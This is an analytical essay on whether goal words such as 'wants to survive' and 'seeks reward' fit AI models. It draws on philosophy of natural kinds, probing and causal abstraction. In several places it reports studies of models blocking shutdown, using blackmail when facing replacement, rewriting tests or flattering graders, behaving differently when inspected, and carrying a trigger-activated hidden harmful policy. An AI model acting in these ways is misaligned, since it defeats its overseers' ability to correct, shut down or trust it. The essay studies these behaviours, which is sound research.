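Critics of scheming research worry that experimenters will read goals into a model's mistakes. The same choices of scenario and coding can equally hide a goal, so that experimenters see only a mistake. "The model was confused" is also a hypothesis about what produced the behaviour, so experimenters need to test it in a case where it could prove false.

Researchers can search for instructions under which a model behaves well, just as they can search for a scenario in which it misbehaves. The Google DeepMind team revised the wording of its instructions after reading the failures and stopped when none were left. Someone who wanted to show that a model was harmless could use the same method on almost any bad behaviour that responds to instructions. The team recognised this danger and tried the same wording on two OpenAI models, which also complied. It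 did not claim that the wording would work elsewhere. Even within that one setting, 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 ignored shutdown orders in a million.

Explaining a model's behaviour as role-play can also excuse too much. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one, and whose behaviour on stage does not predict his behaviour off it. But companies also give models roles in ordinary use, including a name, a job and a set of aims. A model that plays a ruthless employee whenever its instructions seem to call for one could do damage, because its messages go to real people.

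A model's innocent answer to a direct question doesn't settle what its goal is, either. Smith and colleagues note that questioning a model is often a good way to find out what it takes to be true, but may fail when the model is keeping up a lie. The AISI replays show a different problem, in that the models' answers were often correct but their actions did not follow from those answers.

Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They say that the stakes should not change how researchers assess the evidence, and that exaggerated claims damage the whole field's credibility. They are right about what researchers should report as established, but weaker evidence can justify precautions. A laboratory that saw a model block a shutdown in 3 of 25 runs could sensibly restrict the model's access to important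 systems before anyone knew whether to call the cause a goal, a habit or a misunderstanding.

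## Are some vocabularies better than others?

After the shutdown studies, people could describe the same models as preserving themselves or as finishing their tasks. To prefer one description for any reason other than convenience, we need a reason to think some words suit an agent better than others. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about natural kinds. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the world and so supports many inductions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives samples of zinc as an example of a natural grouping, in contrast to a group made up of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Anyone who measures the melting point of one piece of pure zinc knows it for every other piece.

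People can use a familiar word for a long time without trouble even if it doesn't name a natural kind. "Jade", for example, covers two distinct minerals, so a chemist who tests one of them and generalises to all jade may be wrong about the other. "Resists shutdown" could be like "jade" if some models resist because their task is unfinished and others because they misclassify the order as an attack.

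### Similarity standards that evolved

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. O. Quine responded to Goodman's riddle by arguing that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because green things form a kind, and that things form a kind when they are similar. This only renames the problem without an explanation of why human judgements of similarity help us to predict anything. Quine explained it by natural selection, since animals that treated poisonous and edible berries as alike would have left fewer descendants.

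Quine also thought that people can outgrow these inherited standards. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes moving away from the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" towards standards based on scientific hypotheses. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo.

Quine's account helps to explain why "wants to survive" works so well for animals. Selection removed animals that did little to stay alive, and it favoured observers who could tell when a rival was about to fight or flee. The same argument does not extend to AI systems, because developers do not normally reward models during training for staying in operation. A weaker reason to expect the phrase to work for language models is that they learn from a vast amount of text by people who want to stay alive,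 and may reproduce what those people would do.

"Seeks reward" looks more promising because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, but an agent trained this way need not seek reward itself. Evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, yet most animals pursue food, mates and safety without any idea of descendants. The CoinRun agent earned all its reward from coins but learned to go right. A better test would be to tell a trained model that the scoring rule had changed. If it switched to whatever the new rule rewarded, even when this was useless to the user, that would support "seeks reward" over "repeats what used to earn reward", which does not predict the switch.

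### Clusters with a shared mechanism

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that the members of a natural kind need not all share a defining property. Members of a species vary in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and any one feature may be missing. The features still tend to occur together because of mechanisms such as interbreeding. Boyd called such groupings homeostatic property clusters. Some populations fall between two species, and he thought a definition that forced them into one or the other would be misleading, since new species evolve through such intermediate populations.

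How closely a word's definition must fit the facts depends on what the word is for. People can define "fish fork" more or less as they like, but "gene" has to fit the causes of inheritance, because biologists use it to predict and explain. Boyd also discusses mixed cases, such as being legally married in New York State, which involves both the psychology of consent and arbitrary rules about who counts as clergy. "Complied with shutdown" is a mixed case too, because whether the program stopped is a fact about the computer, but the auditor decides how many seconds it may take.

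"Wants to survive" names a cluster of this kind only if several behaviours occur together more often than a model's tasks would lead us to expect, and something in the model explains why. These behaviours might include blocking shutdown, copying its files to another machine, asking for more running time and misleading people who plan to replace it. Researchers could test for a shared mechanism by training a model to stop blocking shutdown, without giving it examples of the other behaviours, and checking whether those also decline. A decline would be good evidence of a shared mechanism, but a lack of one would be harder to interpret, because the model may have kept the mechanism and learned a single exception to it.

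The evidence so far conflicts. The models in the Google DeepMind study sometimes blocked shutdown during a task but accepted it after submitting their answers, which suggests that the blocking was not part of a wider tendency to keep running. In Anthropic's experiment, however, most models used blackmail even when the only conflict was a plan to replace them. The two teams tested different models in very different scenarios, so both results could be right.

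A cluster for "seeks reward" might include rewriting the tests a program is supposed to pass, flattering a grader and exploiting errors in a scoring system. The same training could have strengthened all three through a shared mechanism or as separate habits. Only a model with a shared mechanism should be likely to exploit a way of earning reward that never came up in training.

Ian Hacking objected to treating social categories as natural kinds because classifying people changes how they see themselves and behave. Boyd replied that our theories change the things we classify only through ordinary causes, so our categories still have to fit whatever causal structure results. Similar feedback is likely with AI. Developers who measure "deception" may train their models against whatever the measure detects, and later models' training data may include reports of the results. Properties that auditors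 find clustered together in this year's models could therefore no longer occur together in next year's, so auditors would have to check again.

### One ranking or many

Boyd's kinds depend on what scientists in some field want to explain. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis proposed something bolder, that some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural whatever anyone's interests are. On his view, other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined from these.

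Lewis applied this ranking to the interpretation of behaviour. Because any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, he thought an interpreter should prefer combinations with more natural contents. In his example, we should credit a person with a basic desire to live long, rather than a desire to live long unless born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. The same preference would favour "complies" over "complocks", the invented goal of complying in tests and blocking shutdown everywhere else.

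"Long life" is harder to define for a language model. An operator can stop the running program, keep the file of learned numbers, train those numbers further or run a thousand copies at once. "Survive" could mean that the program keeps running, that the file still exists, or that later versions behave in the same way. A model might act to protect one of these but not the others. A definition of any of them in terms of mass and charge would be too long for anyone to compare with its rivals. "Reward" has a short definition in a training program, but not in physics. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, reports that other philosophers have made a similar complaint about Lewis's approach to science in general. Nobody has the final physics that the ranking requires, so in practice it relies on metaphysicians' intuitions.

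Even with a complete ranking, the preference for natural contents might not suit artificial agents. It is reasonable for people partly because their bodies and lives are much like the interpreter's. For the robot that collects grue stones, the more natural interpretation, "wants green stones", gives the wrong prediction after time t. A defender of Lewis could fairly reply that the interpreter should also have considered how an engineer built the robot, but then evidence about its construction, more than naturalness, would decide the interpretation.

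Goodman denied that any scheme of kinds has this sort of priority. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) he preferred the term "relevant" kinds to "natural" kinds, partly because useful kinds include artificial ones such as musical works and types of machinery. Hacking is also sceptical in *Natural Kinds* (2007), and calls the current state of the subject a "scholastic twilight".

Some vocabularies serve a given purpose better than others, even though no single ranking holds for every purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Dupré's "promiscuous realism", according to which the world contains many real groupings that cut across one another. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies and botanists do not, and each grouping is useful for some purposes. Similarly, an operator who needs to know which models might keep running can group them by whether they resist shutdown, while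 a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to group them by cause. "Wants to survive" and "seeks reward" could therefore both be relevant kinds for some purposes. But once someone has chosen a purpose, such as predicting how a model will respond to a shutdown order in a hospital, how well a word serves that purpose no longer depends on anyone's preferences.

### Real patterns

Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) sets a standard for goal descriptions that does not require natural kinds. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data. His examples are pictures of black and white bars with random specks. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, "bars, except for these dots" is still much shorter than a list of every dot.

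Suppose a log records whether a model complied in each of 1,000 known situations. The full list takes 1,000 bits, one per situation. A simple rule that takes 35 bits to state predicts 900 of the outcomes correctly, and specifying the 100 exceptions takes about 465 more bits. A more complicated rule takes 220 bits to state and predicts 950 correctly, with about 280 bits for the exceptions. Both descriptions come to about 500 bits, half the length of the list, so both rules capture a real pattern. Yet their predictions must differ in at least 50 situations and could differ in as many as 150.

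Dennett accepted that this could happen with minds. Two interpreters could credit the same agent with different beliefs and desires, predict some of its behaviour differently and both describe real patterns, with no deeper fact making only one of them right. Unlike Rajcic and Søgaard, Dennett thought that having a goal consists only of a good enough fit.

By this standard, "wants to survive" is true of an AI system if it shortens the record by more than the length it adds, counting both the phrase and its exceptions. On the Google DeepMind results, "tries to finish the current task" does better because it needs fewer exceptions. "Seeks reward" would qualify if it described a model's shortcuts across many different tasks more compactly than a separate rule for each task would.

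Compactness, like simplicity, doesn't help in choosing between "complies" and "complocks". Dennett would say that the better pattern is the one that keeps predicting correctly, but an auditor has to choose before the most important predictions can be checked. An overall score can also be a poor guide to the cases that matter. The two rules are about equally compact, but the 50 or more runs on which they disagree might include every situation in which the model could do serious damage.

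### Goals as internal states

Many philosophers think that patterns in behaviour are not enough for a system to have beliefs or goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) contrast Dennett's approach, which they call interpretationism, with the representationalism of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role in the system. Likewise, a goal would be an internal state that represents an outcome and steers the agent's actions towards it.

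Imagine two warehouse robots that always go to the lit tile. One stores the tile's position and plans a route to it. The other has light sensors wired directly to its wheels. In an empty room they behave identically, so an interpretationist would describe them the same way, but a representationalist would credit only the first with the goal of reaching the tile. If someone put a crate in front of the lamp, the first robot could drive around it, while the second would lose the light and stop. An interpretationist would then revise the description, but someone who had examined the wiring could have predicted the difference.

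Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious obstacle to attributing beliefs and desires to language models on either view. A small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning a chess game, or all conversations may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

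These replies have different consequences for the two goal predicates. If each conversation is a separate agent, "wants to survive" would mean wanting the conversation to go on, and we could infer little about one conversation from another. A stable goal of pleasing the user, or of getting reward, would support wider predictions. But people can interpret almost any output as serving such a goal, so anyone who claims a model has it would have to say in advance what the model would never do.

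AI agents that write software over many steps make plans, test their work and try again when a plan fails, which strengthens the case that they have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open, partly because these agents get their objectives from a user's prompt. They expect the question to be easier to settle under the representationalist view, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. On that view, a model "wants to survive" only if it has an internal state that represents its continued operation and changes its actions accordingly, in conversations on many subjects.

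### Choosing variables for experiments

James Woodward approached the choice of words as a practical problem for anyone who studies causes. Eberhardt's result suggests that the ability to intervene may not be enough to settle which variables to use, so further criteria would be helpful. Woodward proposed seven, which Rice lists. In simplified form, they recommend variables that

- have a clear answer to what would happen if somebody changed them;
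- have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest when somebody changes them;
- can in principle change independently of the other variables;
- satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means roughly that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can give us further information about it;
- allow causal relations that are as close to deterministic as possible;
- figure in causal relations that stay the same when background conditions change;
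- produce a causal diagram that correctly shows what depends on what.

The second criterion counts against "is nearest the door" in the warehouse robot example, because changing which tile is nearest has different effects depending on how the experimenter does it. The experimenter could make a tile the nearest one by moving the tile or by moving the door. If the lamp is fixed to the door frame, moving the door also moves the light, and the robot follows it, whereas moving the tile leaves the light where it was.

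By the third criterion, "is yellow" and "looks bright to the camera" are a poor pair, because yellow paint reflects more light than dark concrete and repainting a tile therefore changes both. Recording the paint and the lamp's power would be better, since an experimenter can change either alone. A description based on the lamp is also more stable than one based on the door. "Goes to the lit tile" remains true when someone moves the door or repaints the floor, but "goes to the tile nearest the door" becomes false if someone moves the lamp.

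Dong adds that a variable can be suitable for studying one effect and not another. Total cholesterol is a poor predictor of heart disease but may be adequate for some other outcome. Similarly, distance from the door is a poor predictor of where the robot stops but a good predictor of how long it takes to leave the room.

Goals do less well on these criteria. To find out what "wants to survive" causes, an experimenter would have to switch it on or off without changing the rest of the model. They could try new instructions, further training or direct changes to the model's activations, but these methods could easily have different effects. "Seeks reward" has one advantage: an experimenter can precisely control what earns reward. But what earns reward is part of the agent's surroundings, so changing it can provide evidence of the goal without showing how to change the goal.

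Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argued that an earlier version of Woodward's theory had too few constraints on variables, so it either gave no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favored explanations so general that they were almost empty. "The robot goes to suitable tiles" would be such an explanation. The later criteria help, but Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, finds them hard to apply to the loose cluster concepts that social scientists use. They are probably also hard to apply to words such as "power" and "deception".

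Rice argues more generally that scientists usually choose variables from those they can measure and fit into a workable model. He concludes that we can call a successful variable the most natural of those available, but not the most natural without qualification. Auditors choose under the same constraints, and "complied" appears in so many audits partly because a log file records whether a program stopped.

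### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

If some groupings reflect structure in the world, different agents that learn about the same world might come to share them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when this must happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model that assigns probabilities to the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the relation between the observations by a latent, a variable that neither agent observes directly (Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob).

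A latent satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the two observations have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

It satisfies redundancy if one can work it out from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring any one region, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region doesn't help us predict the motion of the molecules in a distant one.

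The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturality is sufficient because Bob's latent must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes any latent Alice can work out from either observation alone. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if she can work it out from that observation alone.

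Real cases rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate form. Let H(A | B) be the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once we know B. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med measures how far Bob's latent is from satisfying mediation and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing just one of the observations.

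Suppose a lamp hangs over either the near or the far tile for a whole day, with equal probability, and a robot goes to the lit tile in 90% of runs. X₁ is the record of five morning runs, and X₂ is the record of five afternoon runs. Alice's latent is the lamp's position. Once she knows it, the morning's results don't help her predict the afternoon's, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because five runs usually reveal where the lamp is, leaving an average uncertainty of only 0.043 bits. If Bob's latent also satisfies mediation exactly, knowing it would leave at most 0.086 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's position. With only one run in each half of the day, the average uncertainty after seeing one half's record would be 0.47 bits and the limit for Bob's latent would be 0.94 bits, barely below the 1 bit of uncertainty from knowing nothing.

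This result requires the agents to agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. If Bob thought that the morning and afternoon runs were unrelated, he would need no latent to explain them, so there would be nothing from which to recover the lamp's position. Even this limited agreement is a strong assumption for an auditor, because a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may make different predictions from the auditor about exactly the cases that matter.

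The theorem concerns what agents can represent and implies nothing about their goals. Two robots could share the concept of the lamp's position while one seeks the light and the other avoids it. Bob's latent may also contain more than Alice's. If it combines the lamp's position with whether an inspector is watching, Alice's concept is still a function of his, but not the reverse. A robot that behaved differently under inspection would then be using information that her vocabulary lacks, even though all the theorem's conditions hold.

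Translating a goal is a further problem. De Blanc (2011) tried to solve it for simple cases in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. He had a computer search for the translation between the two models that best preserved their predictions about movement and observation. The resulting translation matched the right-hand ends of the two corridors, as most people would. The middle position of the longer corridor corresponded about equally to two positions in the shorter one, so a goal of standing in one of those two would have had no clear translation. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is impractical for large models.

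One could also ask whether "wants to survive" is itself a natural latent, though Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss this. X₁ could be a model's behaviour in a set of shutdown tests and X₂ its behaviour when it has a chance to copy its files, with both recorded for many models. The predicate would qualify if either set of results were enough to tell whether a model wants to survive, and if the two sets were independent of each other once this was known. "Seeks reward" could be tested in the same way, using two kinds of shortcut. There may be no natural latent at all, since many pairs of variables do not have one.

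### Do different models learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents, where they exist, to be common in many kinds of minds, because the latents are a compact way to predict one part of the world from another. Their evidence includes everyday observations, such as babies learning new words from a handful of examples, and research on neural networks.

The best-known proposal in that research is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. They suggested that as neural networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. Much of their evidence came from neighbour overlap, which researchers measure by giving two models the same items, listing the items closest to a given one in each model's representation,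 and counting how many appear on both lists. If each list contains 10 of 1,000 other items, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1%.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that a network's size can inflate measures of similarity. After they corrected for this, neighbour overlap still increased with size, but the increase in a measure of overall similarity mostly disappeared. They concluded that models converge mainly on which items are close together. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the possible standards of agreement in a hierarchy, with the convergence that the Platonic hypothesis asserts at the top and neighbour overlap near the bottom.

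The difference matters for goal words because they often group situations that look very different. Two models could both represent a paused job as very similar to a delayed job, and a deleted file as very similar to an erased disk, while only one represents pausing and deletion as related in any important way. High neighbour overlap would therefore not show whether both models had a single concept of shutdown.

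*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, that the measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, which become easier to find as the number of possible comparisons grows. To address this, it proposes studying representations through the tasks for which a system uses them.

A large study of vision models supports a limited form of convergence. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) showed 162 models the same 22,248 photographs of everyday objects and summarised the similarities between the images in each model using 50 dimensions. Each dimension ranks the images by how strongly they show some feature. The researchers then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement) (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*).

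The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed only to about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached roughly two thirds of the practical maximum. These dimensions were also the easiest for people to understand. Raters could find no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly concerned kinds of object, such as animals or food. The shared dimensions were also better than the rest at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted how much it had in common with the others.

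This is good evidence that "animal" and "food" are more than arbitrary labels for these models. But a model's unshared dimensions contributed just as much to its overall pattern of similarities, so a description in shared terms would leave out much of how it groups images. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models were mostly designed for tasks that people find useful, and that the photographs showed familiar objects. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect people's choices rather than the structure of the world.

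Part of the study suggests how convergence could fail for goals. It included 25 networks with the same design and training images, each trained for a different visual task. Their average scores, grouped by type of task, were between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for all the models. The network trained to classify objects had the most in common with other models, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the least. Two systems trained on the same images can therefore still group them differently because they were trained for different tasks.

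## Can a model's internals show which description fits?

Researchers who have a model's files can record every number it computes, which nobody can do with an animal. If the warehouse robot runs on a neural network, they could look for activations that change when somebody moves the lamp, alter those activations, and see whether the robot heads for a different tile. But the activations aren't labeled, so the researchers still have to choose which words to test as descriptions of them.

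### What a probe can find

The simplest way to try a word is to train a probe for it. Suppose the robot's camera faces each of the four tiles in turn, many times over, and a researcher labels each view "nearest the door" or "not nearest the door". The researcher records the activations h at one layer of the network for each view and fits a classifier:

predicted label = g(Wh + b).

The function g turns the weighted sum of activations, plus the constant b, into a probability for each label. Training adjusts b and the weights W until these predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the classifier on views left out of training. This classifier is a linear probe, because it only adds up weighted activations. A non-linear probe has one or more extra layers and can detect more complex patterns.

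A probe's high accuracy shows that the label can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses the labelled property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, explains why. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later layers. The probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the property, or be flexible enough to fit noise.

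High accuracy doesn't show that the label is the best one, either. Suppose the researcher trained separate probes for the charger, the yellow paint, nearness to the door and brightness under the conditions of the original 20 runs. All four labels would mark the same views, so the probes would be identical and equally accurate, even if the network responded only to brightness.

A probe can be useful even if its name misdescribes what it detects. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a language model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, switches on. The researchers who built the detector asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations. It scored over 0.99 at telling prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, on a scale where 0.5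 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers thought that the trigger changed the activations so much that many other directions would also have separated the two groups. If so, the high score is weak evidence that the model represented its own behaviour as dangerous.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on over-flexible probes in 2019. In a control task, the researcher assigns labels at random and trains the same kind of probe on them. Then

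selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 percentage points, so memorising may explain most of its accuracy. If the scores are 95% and 55%, the activations probably carry the information. Other researchers ask how simple a probe can be and still detect the property. Neither check can distinguish "nearest the door" from "brightly lit" while both labels apply to the same views.

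To find out whether a model uses what a linear probe reads, researchers can erase it. If the probe's weights form a direction w, they replace the activations h with

h − (h·w / w·w) w,

which leaves nothing along that direction for the probe to detect. If the behaviour changes, the erased information probably mattered, although the erasure may have damaged other information too. If the behaviour stays the same, the network may have a second copy elsewhere. Researchers can also copy the part that the probe reads from one input to another, or push the activations along the direction, which they call steering.

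These interventions test whether a direction affects the robot's behavior, but not whether the direction has the right name. If the researcher erased the "nearest the door" direction and the robot began to wander, this would look like proof that the robot had been seeking the door, even though the direction stood for brightness. The researcher would still have to move the lamp to discover the mistake.

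### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues used behavioural and internal tests to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. The model had to reach a goal on a grid, which it received as text with symbols for its own position, the goal, walls and open squares, and it chose one move at a time. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. On open floors, all the model's moves followed a shortest route to the goal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% did.

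They then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't affect the size of the grid, the share of walls or the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no statistically significant difference in the model's performance. This is evidence against rules such as "go right", which described the CoinRun agent, because a model following such a rule would have done much worse in some of the altered grids.

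The description "it is trying to reach the goal square" is harder to reconcile with the model's behaviour in the grids with a useless key, mentioned in the first section, where 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another maze, the key lay on one of two equally short routes. The model picked it up in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would have taken each route about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key.

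The description still predicts most of the model's moves, since 97.2% of them were optimal in the grids with a useless key and no door. But an observer who treated the other moves as random would miss a pattern. The 75% figure would be more informative with a baseline, because some wrong moves would have brought the model closer to the key by chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may also have misread its instructions, which included a paragraph on how keys open locked doors even when the grid had no door. In that case, the description "trying to reach the goal square" would be correct, but the model would have a false belief about how to get there. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by removing the paragraph about doors and replacing the key with a gold coin. A model that associates such objects with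 progress should still go out of its way for the coin, while one that had misread the instructions should not.

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before and after it wrote out its reasoning. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was there. A non-linear probe labelled around 70% of squares correctly overall. In grids 11 squares wide, it labelled 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. Its best guess at the goal's position was typically less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

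The large gap between the two probes may arise because the model stores a map in a complicated form, or because the non-linear probe assembled one from scattered traces of the prompt, which contained the entire grid. A control task would help show how much the probe could do by itself.

After the model finished reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to decode. A decoder trained to predict the next ten moves got the first one right 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before the reasoning. From the activations before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.1% of cases, but that is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a grid often keeps moving in the same direction.

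Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded maps, and on average 82.5% did. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They infer that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

But about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted them better than the decoded map did. The researchers attribute this to limiting the probe's output to one square for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several likely squares, the decoded maps did better than the real grid. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a move counts as correct whenever it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates cannot lower the score.

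They also swapped activations between pairs of grids that called for different moves. None of the 456 swaps at a single layer changed the model's move, even at the positions in the text where the probes had decoded the map. Swapping all the layers at once did change it, but that comes close to giving the model the other grid as its input. The information the probes found at a single layer therefore did not control the model's choice by itself, perhaps because other layers held copies.

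The probes could assign each square one of five labels chosen by the researchers: agent, goal, wall, open, or padding for squares outside a smaller grid. Because there was no "key" label, the probes could not show whether the model represented the useless key as something like a goal, which was the most interesting question raised by the behavioural tests. A researcher could easily add that label, but might also try "square worth visiting", which could cover both keys and goals, and the activations would not determine which set of labels to start with.

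### Matching a network to a simple causal model

A probe tests for one property at a time. With causal abstraction, researchers test whether a simple causal model correctly predicts what happens when they intervene on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is "yes" for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon. It is "no" for two circles and a star with a moon.

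A simple causal model for this task has four inputs, two intermediate variables and an answer:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0;

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0;

C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0.

Suppose a very small network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃),

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|.

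It outputs "yes" if y is 0. The alignment map specifies which parts of the network stand for which variables. Here it assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 when both are zero, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way.

To test this map, a researcher runs the network on the input (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". The researcher then runs it on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair does not match, and records that h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces h₁ and h₂ with these values. In the causal model, B₁ changes from 1 to 0, so both pairs are now mismatched and the answer should become "yes". In the network, y becomes |1 − 1| = 0, so the answer is also "yes".

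Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. A wrong map would lower this accuracy. For example, if the map assigned only h₁ to B₁, swapping in a mismatched pair such as (0, 1) would change nothing, because the mismatch shows up in h₂.

The score depends on the map as well as the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one. In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers use a program to search for the map. The most common method, distributed alignment search, rotates the space of activations until a variable lines up with a few of the new coordinates.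 It learns the rotation by optimizing for successful swaps. Geiger and colleagues report that this worked for a network trained on the matching task, but searching for groups of individual neurons did not.

### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm can be matched to any network if

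- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers to the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that the activations always identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and select new activations that make the network give that output. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The swaps then succeed whatever the network was doing before, because the map itself computes the algorithm's output. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about goals was similar, in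 that any reward function fitted any behaviour if the observer could choose the planner freely.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried. They used linear maps and more flexible non-linear ones on small networks that performed the matching task. With linear maps, the scores for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were in earlier layers. With the most flexible maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer indicated where the variables were. The maps still scored over 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

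They also tested Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can examine at many stages of training. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name that person. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't giving the mango. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet a non-linear map matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover these matches, because it assumes that the network can do the task, and the untrained models couldn't.

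The maps had limits. In the matching task, another algorithm, which starts by copying the first object, never scored much above 50%, even with non-linear maps. In the task with names, a map trained on one set of names failed on different names, so it had learned something about the training examples rather than how the model handles names in general.

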